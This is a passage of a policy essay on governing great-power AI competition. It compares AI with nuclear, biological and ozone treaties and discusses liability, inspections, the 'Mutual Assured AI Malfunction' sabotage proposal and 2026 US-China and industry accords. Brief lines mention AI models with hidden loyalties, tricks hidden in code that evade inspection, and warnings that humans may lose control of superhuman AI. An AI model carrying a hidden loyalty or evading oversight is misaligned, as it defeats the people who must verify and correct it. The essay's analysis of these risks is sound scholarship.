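The governments that would have to set up such an authority are often trying to own the same technologies. The Atomic Energy Commission, which built America's nuclear weapons, had this problem on a smaller scale. From 1954, Congress also expected it to promote civilian nuclear power and ensure its safety. When the commission tested bombs in Nevada, it used booklets to tell people living downwind not to worry about the fallout. Congress abolished the commission in 1974 and gave civilian reactors a separate regulator, but the weapons plants stayed under officials who depended on their output.

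One of those plants was Rocky Flats, near Denver, which made plutonium parts for nuclear weapons and polluted its surroundings for decades. The FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency raided it in 1989. The company that ran it for the government pleaded guilty to environmental crimes in 1992 and paid $18.5 million. The long delay before the raid supports the fifth premise, that those best placed to control a dangerous technology also have reasons to race for it. But the raid happened before the Cold War ended, so a government can evidently police its own part in a race to some extent, if it gives the job to people who gain nothing from winning.

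### A remedy for each cause

When fear drives states to race each other, inspections can slow the race. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy all their land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Each country let the other's inspectors watch the destruction and stay outside one of its missile factories for years. By 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles. Inspections make a frightened government more confident that its rival is holding back. They also shorten the time a rival could cheat unnoticed, so a government that wrongly trusts its rival loses less.

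The same treaty shows why a rule against selection has to bind everyone who could gain a lasting advantage by breaking it, though not necessarily every country. China had not signed the treaty and built large numbers of the missiles it banned. The United States left in 2019, mainly because it accused Russia of deploying a banned missile, but American officials also complained that the treaty held them back against China.

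*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) proposes legal limits on the computing power that anyone may use to train or run an AI system, which security features built into the chips would help enforce. Aguirre thinks inspectors could work through the supply chain because only a handful of companies make the specialised hardware. This could restrain even competitors who never agreed to the limits, as long as they needed the chips. But that dependence may not last, since American export restrictions already give China a strong reason to make its own chips.

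If insiders profit from a race, the remedy is to make them pay for the damage and let outsiders see what they are doing. Aguirre wants strict liability for AI systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. The developer would then pay for any harm, even if nobody had been careless. Liability works badly for the largest disasters, because a company can't lose more than it has. It would not stop the project described earlier, which had a 1 per cent chance of doing $5 trillion of damage. If the law also made the company insure $1 trillion of that damage, a fair premium would be $10 billion, slightly more than the $9.9 billion the project can expect to earn.

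Outside oversight depends heavily on who pays the overseers. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors regularly reported readings just under the legal limit. In an experiment published in 2013, Esther Duflo and three colleagues randomly assigned auditors to some factories. A central fund paid these auditors, and other inspectors checked some of their readings. The assigned auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory was within the limit, and their factories cut their pollution.

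### When the remedies get in each other's way

Openness helps the public control insiders, but it can also help a rival. On 12 August 1945, six days after the bombing of Hiroshima, the American government published the physicist Henry Smyth's account of how it had built the bomb. Smyth argued that citizens were responsible for their country's policy and could not decide it wisely without information. Early the next year a Soviet publisher printed about 30,000 copies of a translation. The report probably didn't change much, because Soviet spies had already obtained more detailed information. But a government in a close race might not risk publishing one like it.

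Inspections create a similar problem between states. Dafoe's *AI Governance* describes a trade-off between transparency and security: an agreement has to reveal enough to reassure the other side without revealing what would help it attack. In Iraq in the 1990s, for example, American intelligence officers used United Nations inspections for banned weapons to eavesdrop on Saddam Hussein's guards. In December 1998 the United States and Britain bombed Iraq, and their targets included the units that protected him. Iraq then kept the inspectors out for almost four years. Even a government with no banned weapons may hesitate to admit inspectors if they could expose its defences.

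Outside evaluators need access to an AI company's models and staff to find out whether a system is safe or has a hidden loyalty. But each person given access also gives spies another way to steal the model. If the company lets nobody in, it protects the model from rivals, but the public has to take its word about safety.

States may be able to verify compliance with an agreement while revealing very little. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) suggests that AI systems could examine a rival's code on site and report only whether it complied. The paper calls this idea speculative. Both governments would have to trust the inspecting software, and a trick hidden in someone else's program can be hard to find, as the winning entry in the Underhanded C Contest showed.

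### Three treaties

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention and the Montreal Protocol, which phased out ozone-damaging chemicals, set very different terms.

| | Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | Montreal Protocol (1987) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What members can still have | Nuclear power | Vaccines and defensive research | Substitute chemicals |
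| Who checks | International inspectors, in countries without the bomb | Nobody | Governments report, and scientists measure the air |
| Cost of staying outside | Less nuclear trade | Very little | No trade in the chemicals with members |
| Rule for the strongest states | Five may keep their weapons | Same as for others | Same as for others |

The United States and the Soviet Union drafted the Non-Proliferation Treaty together while they were Cold War rivals. They could agree because it mostly restrained other countries. The five states that already had nuclear weapons promised to negotiate on disarmament but set no deadline, and the treaty gave inspectors no right to enter their weapons plants. The treaty is therefore good evidence that rivals can cooperate to keep a technology from spreading, but only weak evidence that they can agree to give it up themselves.

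Inspections under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty work fairly well because the material for a bomb usually comes from large plants, but they have sometimes failed. Iraq was a member when it started a secret weapons programme, and inspectors discovered how large it was only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991. The International Atomic Energy Agency then wrote a tougher agreement giving inspectors wider access, which most members have since accepted. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

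The Biological Weapons Convention lets members keep germs for peaceful purposes, so whether work is legal depends partly on its purpose. A fermenter that grows bacteria for a vaccine can also grow them for a weapon. The Soviet Union broke the treaty on a huge scale, and members later spent more than six years negotiating an inspection system. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that inspectors would miss violators while exposing the secrets of American drug companies and defence laboratories. For many years the treaty's support office had three staff.

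Still, the convention has probably done some good. No government today openly claims a right to have biological weapons, so one that wants them has to hide the work from its own scientists as well as from foreigners. But signing the treaty also required little sacrifice. President Nixon had already given up the American weapons, which his advisers considered unreliable and unnecessary for a country with nuclear bombs. We can therefore learn little from the treaty about whether states would give up something they badly wanted.

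The Montreal Protocol is the most successful of the three. Countries have phased out about 99 per cent of the chemicals it covers. DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, had fought regulation for years. But it could also profit from selling substitutes, and in 1988 it announced that it would stop making CFCs. Rich countries set up a fund to help poorer ones pay for the change.

The treaty also banned members from trading the chemicals with countries outside it. The economist Scott Barrett has argued that this made joining attractive once enough others had joined. Suppose a country outside the treaty would save $50 million a year by continuing to use CFCs, but would lose $20 million in profit from sales to each large market that joined. It would do better to stay out if two markets had joined but to join if three had, and its joining would give the next country a stronger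 reason to do the same.

Violations of the Montreal Protocol can be detected by measuring the atmosphere, without inspecting factories. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned chemical, CFC-11, had been rising for several years. A year later, scientists used measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace about half of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government cracked down on illegal production, and the emissions fell.

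The treaty that worked best, the Montreal Protocol, dealt with CFCs. These chemicals were useful in refrigerators and spray cans but gave no country much power over another, so states had less reason to race for them than for the technologies covered by other treaties.

### Why great-power rivalry is so hard to govern

Dafoe thinks that rivalry between great powers is among the hardest things to govern. Some new technologies fit institutions that already exist. Self-driving cars, for instance, raise hard questions about insurance and hacking, but traffic safety agencies have the authority to answer them. No agency has authority that both the United States and China accept, and the two countries also disagree about what such an agency should try to achieve. Even a shared goal may not be enough, since nearly every government agrees that nuclear war would be terrible, yet the world still has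 thousands of warheads.

He uses a simple model, the war of attrition, to estimate how much risk rivals might accept. Two players take on growing losses until one gives up. In a standard version, where both are rational and understand the game, each player's losses average a third of what winning is worth to it. If leaders believe that winning a race would improve their position by as much as a nuclear war would worsen it, then on this reasoning they might accept a 33 per cent chance of nuclear war.

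The one-in-three figure is only a rough guide, because it comes from assumptions about how much each side values winning. But leaders may have accepted risks of that size. Kennedy's adviser Theodore Sorensen recalled that the president put the chance of war during the Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and even. Dafoe thinks a real AI race could be worse than the one in the model, because leaders might not understand what kind of contest they were in. Each side might also believe that its own work was safer than its rival's, and take more risks because the other side seemed reckless.

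Dafoe also lists ways AI is harder to control than nuclear weapons, drawing on his earlier work with Waqar Zaidi. Dangerous uses of AI are harder to separate from useful ones, and the useful ones are worth far more than nuclear power. Knowledge of AI is spread across more countries, its risks are harder to understand, and a new cyberweapon is harder to detect than a missile test. In these respects AI is more like biotechnology than nuclear technology, although advanced chips are easier to count than microbes.

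The last difference Dafoe identifies is that a 300th warhead adds little once a state can retaliate after any attack, while better AI might keep bringing an advantage indefinitely. Writing in 2022, he cited China's small arsenal as evidence. China has since roughly doubled it, so even the nuclear race may have had a less definite stopping point than he thought.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and his co-authors, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, doubt that rivals will agree to pause AI development. Armed forces want the capabilities that a pause would forbid, and without inspections each side would expect the other to continue in secret. They also reject a government crash programme to build superintelligence first, because satellites could detect its data centres and China would act before it succeeded.

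"Superintelligence Strategy" proposes that states deter each other from seeking dominance through AI by threatening to sabotage any project that pursues it. It calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. A state would begin by spying on a rival's project. It could then secretly disrupt the training of a model, and after that openly launch cyberattacks on the data centre's cooling or power. The most extreme steps would be missile strikes and, beyond those, wider hostilities.

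Hendrycks and colleagues argue that this threat already exists, because data centres are easy to damage and very hard to protect. Burying one could make construction take three to five times as long, and a rival could sabotage it during that time. To keep the threat from causing a war, they want states to explain in advance what they would attack and why, build large data centres far from cities, and allow inspections that distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary services.

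The scheme is attractive because it needs no treaty and restrains governments as well as companies. Critics doubt it would be stable. Jason Ross Arnold objected in 2025 that states can't reliably observe how close a rival is to superintelligence. For example, counting chips may not reveal a better training method.

Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 5 per cent chance in any year that a rival is making a dash for dominance. Spies detect a real dash 90 per cent of the time, but also raise a false alarm in 10 per cent of the years without one. In 1,000 years there would be 45 correct alarms and 95 false ones. A government that attacked after every alarm would be wrong about two times in three.

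Nuclear deterrence mostly avoids this problem because a state retaliates after an attack that everyone can see. Sabotage has to come before the harm, when the target can still claim that its AI project was for civilian use. Sabotage may also delay a project only briefly. The Stuxnet computer worm destroyed about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges around 2010, and Iran replaced them. After Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, Iran suspended its cooperation with international inspectors. If AI sabotage had the same effect, it would remove the transparency that the scheme needs.

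### What governments agreed in 2026

An agreement does the most good if it changes what competitors gain by racing, lets others check compliance, and binds governments as well as companies. The American and Chinese agreements of 2026 mostly fall short of this, but some could still prevent a misunderstanding.

Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, *Before the first AI crisis*), but the two governments agreed to hold regular talks on AI and open a channel for reporting incidents. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the talks would take place by November. The two governments' statements, quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are almost identical, except that the White House calls the technology "super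 intelligence", President Trump's preferred name, and the Chinese government calls it AI.

In November the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the dialogue had begun. According to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), he expected the two countries to compare ways of testing advanced models before release. This could help if fear is the problem, because each side would learn what the other considers dangerous. The incident channel resembles the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963. Such a channel helps only if both sides answer it, and in February 2023 China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

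Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that, according to Bessent, no major military operation should begin without a person involved. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) cites a Chinese state news agency as saying Xi urged both countries to keep AI under human control. But no written statement from the talks includes the understanding, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it.

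Checking compliance would be very hard even with a written text. An outsider can't tell from a drone's flight whether a person approved the attack, and an officer who has three seconds to approve a machine's recommendation is only formally involved. The understanding is unusual in that it applies to the two governments themselves. They give up little by it at present, since both have their own reasons to keep control of their forces.

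Meanwhile the rivalry continued. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those Chinese companies rent abroad. On 1 December Elbridge Colby, a senior Pentagon official, said that the United States did not want to strangle China but insisted on a favourable balance of power in the region. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) also reports that military officials from the two countries held talks in Washington and Shanghai in November, although work on a memorandum about preventing accidents was going slowly. Chinese officials have to weigh such assurances against the chip restrictions.

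A rule for all serious competitors looks further away. At the APEC summit in Shenzhen, Trump said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology and would not allow it, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting*. The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) reports that Xi has called for international cooperation and offered poorer countries open-source AI. That offer would also spread Chinese technology, so it is not clear evidence that China would accept limits on its own best systems.

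Six AI companies signed a voluntary safety accord at the White House in September. Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) describes its main elements as internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to make it binding. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) says that when officials met the companies on 3 December, each company agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the year and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027.

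The accord helps modestly with the problem of insiders. Because all six companies accept the same duties, none falls behind the other five by hiring auditors. But the companies choose their own auditors, as the factories in Gujarat did before the experiment, and because the accord is voluntary, a company that ignores a bad report faces no legal penalty. The agreed dates also apply only to the companies, and none of them limits what the government may do with AI.

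The European Union has stronger powers. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU's rules for providers of general-purpose AI models. It can demand information, test models, and fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers change incentives much like the Montreal Protocol's trade rules, because American and Chinese companies both want European customers. However, the law exempts AI used only for military, defence or national security purposes, where governments have the strongest reasons to race.

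Some people close to the technology want much more. On 22 November Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, published an essay warning that people might not keep control of a vastly superhuman AI and that researchers needed to leave the "default path". VOA reports that Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, shared the essay and called for an urgent pause in advanced AI development. Wang's warning deserves some weight because he would lose by slowing down, but none of Meta's competitors would gain by following his advice if the others did not.

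### The case against slowing down

Regulation can protect the companies it is supposed to restrain. Suppose a licence to build advanced AI costs $50 million a year in tests and paperwork. That is 0.1 per cent of revenue for a company that earns $50 billion, but half the revenue of one that earns $100 million. Something like this seems to have happened after the European Union's privacy law took effect in 2018. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg found that websites soon used 15 per cent fewer outside technology suppliers, and that the market for those suppliers became 17 per cent more concentrated.

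Lawmakers can reduce this problem by applying the strictest rules only to the most powerful systems, as Aguirre proposes. They may not want to remove it entirely, because fewer teams usually means less risk in the race model of Armstrong and colleagues. But with fewer companies, fewer people would control the technology, which makes it easier for one of them to misuse it.

Delaying advanced AI could also lead to deaths. About 60 million people die each year, so if AI would prevent 1 per cent of those deaths, a one-year delay would result in 600,000 more. Counting only people alive today, the delay would still be expected to save more lives than it lost if it lowered the chance of human extinction by more than about one in 13,000. People who think the danger is substantial will consider that a small reduction to ask for, but people who think the danger is negligible, or who expect the delay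 to achieve nothing because other countries would continue development, will not.

That last worry is the most common objection to slowing down. Bessent argues that American companies have to keep their lead because it is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Amodei wants to slow down, but in his September 2026 essay "We Must Pace the Frontier" he accepts that democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead, so he wants to make their lead as large as possible.

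In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, doubts that any lead over China would be enough for the United States to slow down. When people in Washington told her that the country should get further ahead so that it could then slow down, she asked how far, and nobody had a clear answer. She thinks they are reacting to fear more than to evidence. They point out that China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but power is of limited use to an AI company that can't get enough advanced chips. They also worry about Chinese researchers going home, yet 87 of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019 were still at American institutions in 2025.

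Her evidence suggests that China would not quickly overtake the United States during a short slowdown. It doesn't show that the American lead is long enough for the slowdown of several years that Lifland thinks safety requires. A slowdown that long would require an agreement with China that both countries could verify. For a shorter slowdown, the government could say in advance how large a lead it considers sufficient, so that companies and voters would at least know when the country had reached it.
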